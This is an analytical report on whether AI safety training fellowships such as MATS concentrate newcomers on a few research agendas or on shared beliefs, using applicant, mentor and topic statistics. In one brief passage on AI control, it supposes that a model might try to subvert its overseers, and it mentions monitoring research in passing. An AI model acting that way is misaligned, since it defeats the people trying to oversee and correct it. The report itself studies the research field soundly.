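# Do AI safety training programs narrow the field's research agendas and worldviews?

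## What are AI safety training programs, and what would it mean for them to narrow the field?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. Many people enter it through training programs, which are structured courses, fellowships and mentored projects that last from a few days to a few months. Most are free for participants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview of hiring compiled in April 2026, describes research fellowships as the apparent default way for researchers to enter the field and forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026.

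Critics think the programs crowd newcomers into a few fashionable research topics that happen to have supervisors, and pass on one community's assumptions about AI. Defenders reply that the programs support a range of research approaches and respond to evidence and to demand for staff, and that some crowding is sensible if some topics are better than others.

### The way in

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, describes the usual route as a series of levels. It begins with an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which is free and takes 30 hours online in discussion groups of about eight people. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022. Next come a bootcamp for engineering skills, an unpaid part-time project under a mentor (an experienced researcher who chooses and supervises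 newcomers), a full-time paid fellowship, and finally a job. Some people leave with a grant to work independently, or go on to a doctorate. Others skip levels, and the guide recommends that machine-learning researchers with several publications apply straight to the top fellowships or to jobs. Its author estimates that the move into the field takes the median person a year or more.

Completing one level also helps people get into the next. According to the same guide, a BlueDot certificate improves an applicant's chances elsewhere, and many mentors assume that fellows already know the bootcamp material. Later programs also tend to be more selective. SPAR, a part-time program, accepted roughly 20% of people who applied to three to five of its projects in fall 2025, while MATS, a full-time fellowship, accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. People who reach a full-time fellowship have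 therefore often learned one program's syllabus and been selected by another, so a slant in the earlier programs would carry over even if the fellowship added none of its own.

### Inside a mentored program

MATS runs for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London and publishes more data than any other training program, so general claims about these programs rely heavily on its data. It calls its participants fellows (formerly "scholars"). The fellows working under one mentor or team form a stream, and each stream has a research agenda, meaning a line of work with its own problem, its own methods and some account of how it would reduce risk. Streams are grouped into broader tracks. MATS reports that its latest cohort, which finished on December 4, 2026, had seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and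 field-building.

For the summer 2026 cohort, for example, applications opened in mid-December and closed on January 18. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants in an analysis of its own selection. A language model screened them and then scored those who passed against rubrics, and about 600 went on to apply to particular streams. Each stream ranked its own applicants. About 120 people received offers, and about 63 more went on a waiting list.

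The scoring formula for MATS's empirical track matters for narrowing because it favors people who already do the kind of work done in the program's streams. According to MATS, research skill makes up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. But the program first multiplies the research-skill score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is adjacent, and by 0.60 if it is distant. A strong researcher from a distant field who would score 8 out of 10 for research skill therefore gets 4.8, which lowers the overall score by 1.6 points. The program has an obvious reason to do this, since fellows have only 12 weeks and relevant experience saves time.

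MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals for each fellow. Fellows spend the first weeks choosing a project, and mentors differ in how much choice they allow. After that, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually also see a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and stalled work. The two milestones are a proposal or research plan and a poster at a closing symposium. MATS's *Summer 2025* records that the previous summer's program, which had 98 fellows, ended with a symposium of ten spotlight talks and a poster session covering every project.

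About 75% of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestones. MATS estimates that this extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. It also reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, though *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that such a prestigious program may well place its people better than most other programs do.

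ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, teaches everyone the same syllabus. Its May and June 2026 round spent a week each on neural-network basics (optional), the internals of language models, reinforcement learning, and tests of language models, followed by a week of small projects. That round drew 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. No mentor picks a topic for participants, so any narrowing would come from the syllabus. SPAR is closer to MATS but much looser. For spring 2026, it offered more than 130 remote projects, each lasting three months at 5 to 20 hours a week, and required no previous research experience. Its mentors came from organizations as different as Google DeepMind and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

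### The agendas

Six agendas come up often in arguments about these programs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations, a bit like working out what a program does by reading its machine code. Evaluations test what models can do or tend to do, especially what is dangerous. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, has knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons, or understands its own situation.

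Scalable oversight researchers study how people with limited time, and perhaps less ability than the system they are supervising, can check its work well enough to train it. AI control researchers make the more pessimistic assumption that the model may be trying to subvert its overseers, and look for procedures that keep it from doing serious damage even if it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production, whereas developers are already applying control techniques to AI agents in use.

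Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and rational choice are. One MATS stream, for instance, tries to identify the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. Technical governance provides the technical analysis and tools needed to govern AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists three uses for it: identifying where intervention is needed, judging whether proposed measures would work, and designing mechanisms to enforce them.

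These labels are coarse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, divides the agenda into six orientations with different goals and assumptions. Some interpretability researchers want a complete account of a model's workings, and others will settle for whatever helps with a practical safety problem. A cohort can therefore look concentrated or varied depending on how finely someone categorizes its research.

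### Topics and beliefs

"Narrowing" can mean that programs concentrate research on fewer topics, or that they make people's beliefs more alike. Either can be true without the other, though critics often treat them as one claim.

Fellows in a training program can mostly share a research topic while holding different worldviews, meaning connected sets of beliefs about how AI will develop, which risks matter most and what would help. In a hypothetical cohort of twenty, sixteen fellows work on interpretability and the other four each work on a different topic. Five of the twenty expect AI to overtake people within three years and fear that it will seize power. Another five expect the same speed but worry about criminals and governments misusing it. Five think such systems are decades away, and the last five think the real danger is a slow loss of human influence over the economy. Two fellows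 picked at random have a 63% chance of sharing a topic but only a 21% chance of sharing a worldview.

A second hypothetical cohort of twenty fellows is spread evenly over ten topics, from treaty verification to pandemic defense. Eighteen of them expect AI to seize power within three years, and the other two disagree with them and with each other. Two fellows picked at random would share a topic only 5% of the time but a worldview about 81% of the time. A chart of the cohort's projects would show the variety of topics but not the similarity in worldview.

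The two cohorts would also fail in different ways. If interpretability turned out not to work, the interpretability-heavy cohort would lose most of its work, but its members would have different ideas about what to try next. If a quick AI takeover turned out to be the wrong thing to prepare for, most of the ten-topic cohort's projects could have the same flaw. A program can widen its range of topics by recruiting mentors in new areas, as MATS did when it added biosecurity in autumn 2026, but that would do little to widen the range of beliefs if the same sort of person filled the new places.

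Research agendas and worldviews are connected, since beliefs guide the choice of topic. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years has a good reason to prefer AI control research to a mathematical research program that might take twenty. A lopsided set of topics is therefore evidence about beliefs, but only weak evidence, because people also choose topics for the mentor, the job prospects or the fun of the problem.

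The worry about beliefs is older than MATS, which began in late 2021. In a 2020 essay on intellectual diversity in AI safety, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author complained that people in the field hardly thought outsiders worth talking to until they had absorbed a set of basic premises. These were roughly the premises of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The author argued that if everyone must read the same things to get in, everyone is more likely to make the same mistakes. The essay's example was the claim that AI will improve in a sudden leap. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher, had argued that the classic case for this claim confused two different events, a jump to human-level AI and a jump from there to something far beyond it. The essay's author suspected that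 more such confusions had not yet been found.

The essay's author acknowledged that nobody asks biology students to ignore earlier biologists, and that newcomers who skip the reading waste time reinventing earlier work. But the author argued that AI safety is younger than biology and has far fewer testable facts to keep shared errors in check. The distinction seems fair, though it has weakened somewhat since 2020 because researchers can now run experiments on highly capable models.

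In the comments, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, rejected the premise that the field was such a monoculture. Irving had started work on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and despite knowing of MIRI and disliking its approach. Irving brought a feel for numerical algorithms, and so for how arguments about ideal reasoners hold up when every calculation contains some error. Irving did not reject the classic arguments, and thought many of them were easy to repair. The essay's author replied that such people seemed rare, but admitted that this was only an impression. Irving's case shows that people could come to the field another way, though neither side had counted how many did. The complaint has persisted. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths,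 by building an intellectual world outside the universities.

### Three ways a cohort can become narrow

Three things could explain why nearly all the fellows in a program think alike. Perhaps only people with those views applied, in which case the program may have had nothing to do with it. The program may have selected people with those views from a more varied pool. Or the fellows may have arrived with different views and converged after a few months of sharing lunches and mentors. Critics tend to have convergence in mind, but a survey showing that fellows think alike would fit all three explanations.

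One could test whether any narrowing comes from who applies by comparing applicants with people who could do the work but never applied. There is some reason to expect the two groups to differ, since ARENA says it advertises in "relatively narrow channels", such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to reach people who already know something about AI safety.

Testing whether selection narrows the field requires comparing accepted and rejected applicants of similar skill. ARENA's criteria include how likely a person is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. MATS found that, of the types of reference it looked at, one from an AI safety organization best predicted selection. That could be because insiders favor insiders, or because these referees are good judges of this kind of work.

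Convergence is the hardest to establish because it requires following the same people over time. Economists have faced a similar problem. Laboratory experiments had suggested that economics students behave more selfishly than others, and many economists blamed the teaching. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) checked this using 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich, where every student decides each semester whether to give a few francs to two funds for fellow students. Across all years, 61.8% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students. But there was already a gap among first-semester students, 68.0% compared with 72.8%, before any of them had heard an economics lecture.

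The gap looked wider later on, but Frey and Meier traced this to the point at which students specialize rather than to the lectures. After about two years of common basic study, 66% of those who went into political economics gave, compared with 54% of those who chose business economics. They concluded that the business students were more selfish because more selfish people chose the subject.

More than one route can operate at once. Espín and coauthors surveyed over 500 students. Economics students reported more self-interest than others from the first year onward, but only the senior ones were more likely to expect higher unemployment benefits to discourage people from working. The researchers interpreted this as selection for self-interest and indoctrination in beliefs about other people. The survey compares younger students with different, older ones, so it is weaker evidence of change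 than Zurich's records, which follow the same people. If the pattern carried over to AI safety, fellows might have cared about catastrophic risk long before they applied and picked up their particular forecasts at the program.

ARENA already surveys its participants before and after the program. In 2026 their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. ARENA could add questions about which risks matter most and when powerful AI will arrive. Such a survey would still need a comparison group, since news about AI can change everyone's mind in the same three months. People on MATS's waiting list who never received a place would be a good comparison group, because they came close to getting in but would have spent the summer somewhere else.

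## How concentrated are the topics that newcomers work on?

Most of the available figures on newcomers' topics come from MATS, which has counted topics differently from one cohort to the next. In summer 2023 it had 60 fellows under 15 mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, about a third of their projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and about a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. Other fellows worked on agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, or activation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs. Some projects fell under more than one heading, so the shares overlap.

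The next cohort did far more interpretability. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the presentations at the closing symposium featured interpretability of some kind, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability filled the whole first day of the two-day symposium.

In a comment on the retrospective, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, broke the topics down by fellow instead of by talk. He put 44% of the 63 fellows in interpretability, 18% in evaluations or demonstrations, 17% in oversight or control, 8% in agent foundations and 3% in formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified. He did not say what the other 10%, about six fellows, worked on.

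So interpretability's share of the same cohort was 52%, 44% or 37%, depending on what was counted. The 52% is probably the highest because a project could feature interpretability without being mainly about it. The 44% is the most useful measure of how newcomers spent their time because it counts people.

A single mentor can change these numbers a lot. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, all in mechanistic interpretability. They made up 16% of the cohort and more than a third of its interpretability fellows. Sixteen of that winter's mentors were also new to the program. The rise in mechanistic interpretability from a fifth of projects to 37% of talks in half a year may therefore reflect which mentors took part more than a lasting trend.

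Still, a cohort's topics can shape the field for some time. Nanda wrote in the same comment thread that fellows often, but not always, want to stay in the area of their MATS project. MATS was also large relative to the field. Rocket and colleagues compared its roughly 60 fellows with a total of about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

### The effective number of agendas

It helps to have one figure for how concentrated a cohort is. The effective number of agendas is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

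effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

Here p₁ is the share of fellows on one agenda, p₂ the share on another, and so on. If four agendas each have a quarter of the fellows, the effective number is 4. If one agenda has 70% of the fellows and three others have 10% each, the effective number is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or 1.9, so the cohort is about as concentrated as one split evenly between two agendas. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity in a habitat.

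The sum in the denominator is the chance that two fellows drawn at random share an agenda, if the same fellow can be drawn twice. The effective number is 1.5 for the hypothetical cohort with sixteen of its twenty fellows in interpretability, and 10 for the one spread evenly over ten topics.

For MATS in winter 2023-24, treating the unexplained 10% as one more group, the calculation is:

0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17² + 0.08² + 0.03² + 0.10² = 0.272, and 1 / 0.272 ≈ 3.7

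That cohort is fairly concentrated, but its members did not all work on the same thing. How the last 10% are counted hardly affects the result, which would be 3.8 if those six people had each pursued a separate agenda.

The choice of labels matters much more. If Kidd had split interpretability into "mechanistic" and "other" in the same proportion as the symposium talks, the 44% would have become about 31% and 13%, and the effective number would have risen from 3.7 to 5.2 without anyone changing projects. The measure is comparable between two cohorts only if both are sorted with the same labels, and MATS has changed its labels.

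### From agendas to tracks

For winter 2024-25, MATS sorted its 77 fellows by their mentor's track. Oversight and control had 24 fellows (31%), interpretability had 18 (23%), evaluations had 17 (22%), agency had 10 (13%) and governance had 8 (10%). "Agency" included agent foundations, cooperative AI and research on how a system could learn human values. The effective number of tracks is 4.4, out of a maximum of 5.

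This looks like a clear drop in concentration. If formal verification is merged with the unexplained remainder, the previous winter also has five groups, with an effective number of 3.6. MATS had meanwhile decided to take fewer interpretability mentors, and its mentor figures are consistent with that. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of mentor applicants but only 18% of accepted mentors. Oversight and control rose from 21% of applicants to 29% of accepted mentors, and evaluations from 16% to 21%. Governance and agency each made up 17% of applicants and 16% of accepted mentors.

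The figures for the two winters are not fully comparable, because Kidd's earlier figures describe the fellows' research and the later ones describe the mentors'. A fellow with a control mentor could still have worked on interpretability. But this difference probably does not explain the whole drop in interpretability's share. For the share to have stayed at 44%, 16 of the 59 fellows outside the interpretability track would have had to work on interpretability.

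MATS then changed its tracks, and applicants for summer 2026 chose from empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. MATS describes the empirical track as its largest and says the work in it shares a method, running machine-learning experiments, rather than an agenda. The track includes interpretability, control, scalable oversight, evaluations, robustness, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

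The empirical track would cover most of three separate tracks from winter 2024-25: oversight and control, interpretability, and evaluations. If all three counted as empirical, 59 of that winter's 77 fellows (77%) would be in one track, and the effective number of tracks would fall from 4.4 to 1.6. Comparing the old and new tracks directly would therefore make it look as if MATS had suddenly narrowed to a single subject.

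A label's meaning can also change while the label stays the same. MATS still lists Nanda's summer 2026 stream under interpretability, but its projects need not involve studying a model's internals. Some may involve reading a model's written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, ran a stream on finding a mathematical explanation of how neural networks behave, which could reasonably be listed under either theory or interpretability.

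Coarse labels may also hide growing variety. There were four fellows for every mentor in summer 2023, but almost as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026. More mentors usually means more distinct projects, although many of the 2026 mentors supervised projects jointly.

A fair comparison would require relabeling every cohort's projects using a single list of agendas. This is feasible because MATS's web pages for past cohorts list many of the resulting papers with their abstracts, but it would miss projects that never became papers.

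### Summer 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from the analysis of summer 2026 selection that MATS generated in May 2026. The analysis has no named author and appears to be machine-assisted. For example, MATS notes on the front page that a bug report was "Saved to project memory". The counts seem more reliable than the commentary, some of which conflicts with the tables. According to the text, theory and compute applicants got through most stages at higher rates than empirical applicants. In the table beside it, empirical applicants did better than compute applicants at every stage, and better than theory applicants at three of the four stages.

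MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers 2,203 applications and 126 offers:

| Track | Applicants who chose it | Offers to those applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 (76%) | 107 (85%) |
| Theory | 687 (31%) | 36 (29%) |
| Policy and strategy | 445 (20%) | 17 (13%) |
| Technical governance | 373 (17%) | 20 (16%) |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 (13%) | 6 (5%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because applicants could choose several tracks, and the 126 people with offers had made 186 choices in total. Someone who chose both empirical and theory appears in both rows, even if a theory mentor made the offer. The 85% is therefore the share of successful applicants who were open to empirical research, not necessarily the share who did it. The overlap also makes it impossible to calculate an effective number, which requires shares that add up to 100%.

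People with empirical interests made up 76% of applicants but received 85% of offers, which suggests that selection somewhat favored them. That could be because most places were in empirical streams, because these applicants were stronger, or because of how MATS scored them.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides the empirical streams by agenda. In the table, an applicant is "ranked" if at least one stream in the cluster listed them for an offer or a waiting-list place.

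| Cluster | Streams | Applicants | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

The 35 entries represent 34 streams, because one stream spans interpretability and control and appears twice. Control, oversight and evaluations account for 24 of the entries, or 69%. The effective number of clusters is 3.4.

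Interpretability was easily the largest agenda at MATS two and a half years earlier. By summer 2026 it was third among the empirical streams, though nearly as many people applied to it as to control and oversight. The table undercounts interpretability because MATS left out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately. Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows over the years. The table also omits three other streams that had dropped out.

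Some streams could have gone into a different cluster. MATS put three mixed streams under evaluations. One listed biorisk, security and safeguards, another combined capability evaluations with security and robustness, and the third combined capability evaluations with control and monitoring. Moving two of these to security and one to control would leave evaluations with eight streams, the same as interpretability. The effective number would only rise from 3.4 to 3.6, so these decisions affect the ranking of the agendas more than the overall concentration.

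Streams also differ in size, so none of this shows what share of fellows work on each agenda. The fellows in MATS's "megastream", for example, can't all be grouped under one agenda, because researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects on control, oversight, model internals, security and the welfare of AI systems.

### Other programs

Topic breakdowns of other programs are scarce, but some of these programs clearly have a different mix. GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, runs a fellowship devoted to that area, in which each fellow chooses their own governance project, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, also puts more weight on governance than MATS does. A commenter on MATS's winter 2023-24 retrospective, who worked in AI policy, wrote in 2024 that two-thirds of ERA's fellows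 would be doing governance or technical governance. That figure is second-hand and covers only one cohort's plans, but it is much higher than the 10% of MATS fellows who worked under governance mentors the following winter.

Anthropic's fellowship looks closer to MATS. When Anthropic launched it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, it listed adversarial robustness, dangerous-capability evaluations and scalable oversight as examples of research areas. The list doesn't show how many fellows work in each area. But the areas resemble the largest clusters at MATS, and Anthropic researchers also mentor there, so the fellowship probably does little to spread newcomers across more topics.

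PIBBSS is a fellowship that brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. It reported that its 2024 projects engaged more with current machine-learning systems than the previous year's had. If so, one of the programs most likely to add unusual topics was becoming more like the others, though it is hard to know how much without the share of projects on each topic.

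Figures for SPAR, the London program LASR Labs and the Berkeley fellowship Astra would show whether MATS is typical. SPAR's figures matter most, because it offered more projects in a single round than a MATS cohort has fellows.

A program that covers only one agenda can still make newcomers' topics less concentrated overall. Suppose a governance fellowship with 30 participants had run alongside MATS in winter 2023-24. If governance counts as one agenda, the fellowship's effective number of agendas would be 1, the lowest possible. But pooling its 30 participants with the 63 MATS fellows would raise the effective number from MATS's 3.7 to 4.4. So critics who want to show that programs narrow the field need figures for all the programs combined, which can't be worked out from MATS's figures alone.

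### Published research

Newcomers may be working on the same topics as everyone else. The best available check is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which covers 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Its main question was whether safety research addresses racism, but it also includes a count of topics. Three topics accounted for 72% of the papers: interpretability (34.9%), red-teaming (19.3%) and alignment training, which trains models to behave as intended (18.2%).

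To get these figures, Silva collected 69,344 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and analyzed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Silva used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. A second model then reviewed the 3,172 safety candidates, kept those in which safety was at least as important as the paper's other goals, and assigned each a main topic from a list of 19.

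To check the labels, Silva had a model from a different family classify samples of the papers. The two sets of labels matched on broad topic group for 85% of the papers compared. They matched less well on whether safety was important enough in a paper for it to count, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The split between topics is therefore more reliable than the total of 2,182.

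The definition of safety affects the split too. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability. But interpretability research on toy models could also count as safety if it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, which probably raises interpretability's share. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition, and Silva's first pass classified only 27% of that study's safety papers as safety.

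The study left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. It also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. This is a particular problem for evaluations, because new ones are often published as benchmarks.

Subject to those limits, published safety research looks about as concentrated as MATS. Its effective number of topics is 4.9 across Silva's 19 topics, or 4.1 across the study's seven broader groups. For MATS, the effective number was 3.7 across six groups in winter 2023-24 and 4.4 across five the next winter. The labels differ, so small gaps aren't meaningful, but there is no sign here that MATS fellows concentrate on far fewer agendas than other researchers.

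Newcomers at MATS do concentrate on different topics from those of conference papers. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, two on control and 113 on scalable oversight, together 5.8% of the total. At MATS in summer 2026, these subjects made up more than two-thirds of the empirical entries. Some of the gap arises because Silva's count leaves out reports and benchmark tracks, and because MATS's figures are more recent. But the gap is too large for MATS to be just following trends at academic conferences. If MATS narrows what newcomers work on, it narrows it toward subjects that AI safety organizations and AI companies care about and that conferences have rarely published.

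Shares can also be misleading when a field is growing. In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six of 34 to about eight of 1,282. Many agent foundations researchers publish outside conferences, so the true numbers are higher. Even so, the five or so MATS fellows who worked on the topic in winter 2023-24 were a noticeable addition to a very small group.

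## Who decides what newcomers work on?

At MATS, several groups influence what newcomers work on, and no one assigns topics centrally. The program picks advisors, the advisors rate prospective mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and says it needs one because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety. The staff still have a say at every step. Other programs publish much less about how they choose, so most of what follows applies only to MATS.

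The early steps matter most for the range of topics. An applicant can work on treaty verification at MATS only if the program has already accepted a mentor in that area and given that mentor places to fill.

### Choosing the mentors

At first, Kidd chose mentors informally. He said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that for the second cohort, which had about 30 participants, he mostly picked researchers whose writing had influenced him or who spent time in the same shared office. When MATS got funding for 60, he began to worry that choosing mentors this way was an arbitrary way to steer a field, because early choices of research direction can have "massive founder effects".

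By winter 2023-24, MATS was judging would-be mentors on six questions, which Rocket and colleagues set out:

- How much would additional work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
- What do trusted experts think of the researcher and the agenda?
- How much could the field learn by exploring the agenda, and could it open up a new approach if the field needs one?
- How much research and mentoring experience does the researcher have?
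- What would the researcher do without support from MATS?
- How would supporting this researcher and their fellows shape ideas and talent across the field?

On the last two questions, Rocket and colleagues warned that MATS was so large relative to the field that supporting too many mentors with a similar style of research could accidentally steer the whole field. Suppose, for example, that 100 of the field's 500 technical researchers work on one agenda, half of each 60-person cohort joins it, all the fellows stay in the field, and nobody else enters. One cohort would raise the agenda's share from 20% to 23%, and five would raise it to 31%. MATS said it focused on improving its next cohort and put little effort into planning further ahead, which could make a gradual shift like this easy to miss.

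For winter 2024-25, MATS had 12 outside advisors score would-be mentors from 1 to 10. It had listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom these 12 were available. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases. Most advisors concentrated on applicants from their own area, which makes the ratings better informed but also means that an agenda's supporters help rate its mentors.

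MATS accepted only 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied, compared with 61% in oversight and control. Advisors favoring their own areas probably doesn't explain the gap, since six of the 12 worked on interpretability, as many as worked on control or red-teaming. A likelier explanation is the program's earlier decision to cut back on interpretability.

One reader objected that counts of advisors by field were not enough to judge the process, and asked for names. MATS had promised the advisors anonymity, but it later named 10 of the 12 with their consent. At least three of them, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, had been MATS mentors. MATS says it disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, but established mentors still helped choose new mentors. For the following summer, MATS added five advisors, including Ben Garfinkel, who had criticized the classic argument for a sudden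 leap in AI.

Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in summer 2026 and that 30 advisors reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40% outright. Among the rest, it judged returning mentors on their past ratings and favored some new applicants whose agendas it thought deserved a boost. The program has the most freedom to widen or narrow its range of topics when it chooses from this middle group.

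### When mentors are scarce

MATS did not always have that freedom. It accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, and a year later it turned away only about two people. It accepted 44% of mentor applicants in winter 2024-25, 27% in winter 2026, and about 20% in summer 2026, by Kidd's account. In the early years, the mix of topics largely reflected who was willing to mentor, and the program could change it only by recruiting. Since about 2024, the program has had much more choice over the mix.

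A program's work on governance can be limited by the supply of interested people, but the program can also change that supply. In the comments on MATS's winter 2023-24 retrospective, a reader named Akash, who worked in AI policy, argued that the cohort's interests resulted from the program and its selection process, since MATS chose both the mentors and the fellows and could have chosen more people interested in governance. Kidd replied that he had tried. For summer 2023, MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers, some on Akash's recommendation, and only one was interested in mentoring. Another attempt that winter had little success.

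Kidd thought other fellowships were already making good use of the available governance mentors. He also suspected that some policy researchers did not want to be associated with MATS because of its links to the Berkeley AI alignment community. MATS still contacted 25 more researchers, invited them to spread the word, and heard from seven who were interested. It had four governance mentors for summer 2024, and 15 governance researchers applied to mentor the following winter. Kidd was right that MATS could not have had a large governance track in 2023, but Akash was also right that this could change, and about a year and a half of recruiting changed it.

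MATS turned down 200 mentors, which is hard to reconcile with Kidd's view that mentorship is the field's main bottleneck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports his view, finding plenty of junior technical researchers and too few senior ones to guide them. MATS may have a surplus of mentors partly because supervising a few fellows for 12 weeks takes much less time than managing staff all year. Kidd thinks 100 to 150 of the mentors MATS turned down were good enough, and he passes their names to other programs. MATS itself is now limited more by its number of places than by its supply of mentors.

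### How many fellows each mentor gets

The 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS in winter 2024-25 wanted 223 fellows in total. MATS had planned for 80, so it had to decide how many each mentor would get.

A year earlier, MATS had divided fellows among mentors by asking where one more fellow would add the most value. Rocket and colleagues explain that an experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a less experienced mentor got a first, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Later, MATS relied on its advisors' recommendations and ratings, along with feedback from staff and past fellows.

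The number of fellows each mentor takes can change the mix of topics even after the program has chosen its mentors. In the winter 2024-25 MATS program, interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, compared with 2.2 in oversight and control, 2.1 in evaluations, 1.7 in agency and 1.3 in governance. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a preference for interpretability. MATS does not break down the reasons by track.

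### Matching applicants to streams

Until 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, and some set specialized tests. In winter 2023-24, the mathematician David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Tests like these select people who already know the agenda or can learn it quickly. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor.

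For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants centrally before any stream saw them. According to MATS, 1,187 people who had passed the first screen went no further after scoring. The streams then left 615 of the remaining 804 unranked. A scoring rule can therefore affect more people than the mentors' judgments do.

The rule most relevant to narrowing lowers an empirical applicant's research-skill score when their past work is further from the streams they want. It multiplies the raw score of an applicant with distant experience by 0.60, so they need a raw score 1.67 times as high to match an applicant with direct experience. If the applicant with direct experience scores above 60% of the maximum, the one with distant experience can't match them on research skill and has to make up the difference on technical execution or soft skills.

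MATS set these multipliers by judgment and checked them afterwards. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tried other values on 480 applicants, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream, to see whether any would better predict the mentors' rankings. None improved the prediction by more than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so MATS saw no reason to change the multipliers.

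This check is weaker than it sounds. MATS only tried values between 0.40 and 0.70 for distant experience, so it never tested removing the discount. Most of the 480 had already passed a cutoff based on the discounted score. The target was also mentors' preferences, which can differ from how well fellows perform. MATS found this difference with a programming test. Over three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS has not shown that relevant experience predicts good research any better than the test did.

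The multiplier makes each cohort match the mentors' current research more closely, so newcomers are less likely to bring a method the mentors have never used. It does this without favoring any one agenda. Its effect also depends on which streams exist. An experimental psychologist might count as "distant" for a control stream but "direct" for a stream on how people come to trust AI advice, if MATS had one.

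Mentors can still get around the central score. Nanda, for example, has a separate selection process that includes a training period. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 of his trainees failed the central scoring, but that streams ranked 57% of them anyway, mostly through his process.

Applicants have a say too, but they often don't get their first choice. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Forty of them (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined their fourth choice or lower, and 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. These figures don't show how many people had to change agendas, since someone whose first four choices were all control streams would have worked on control in any of them.

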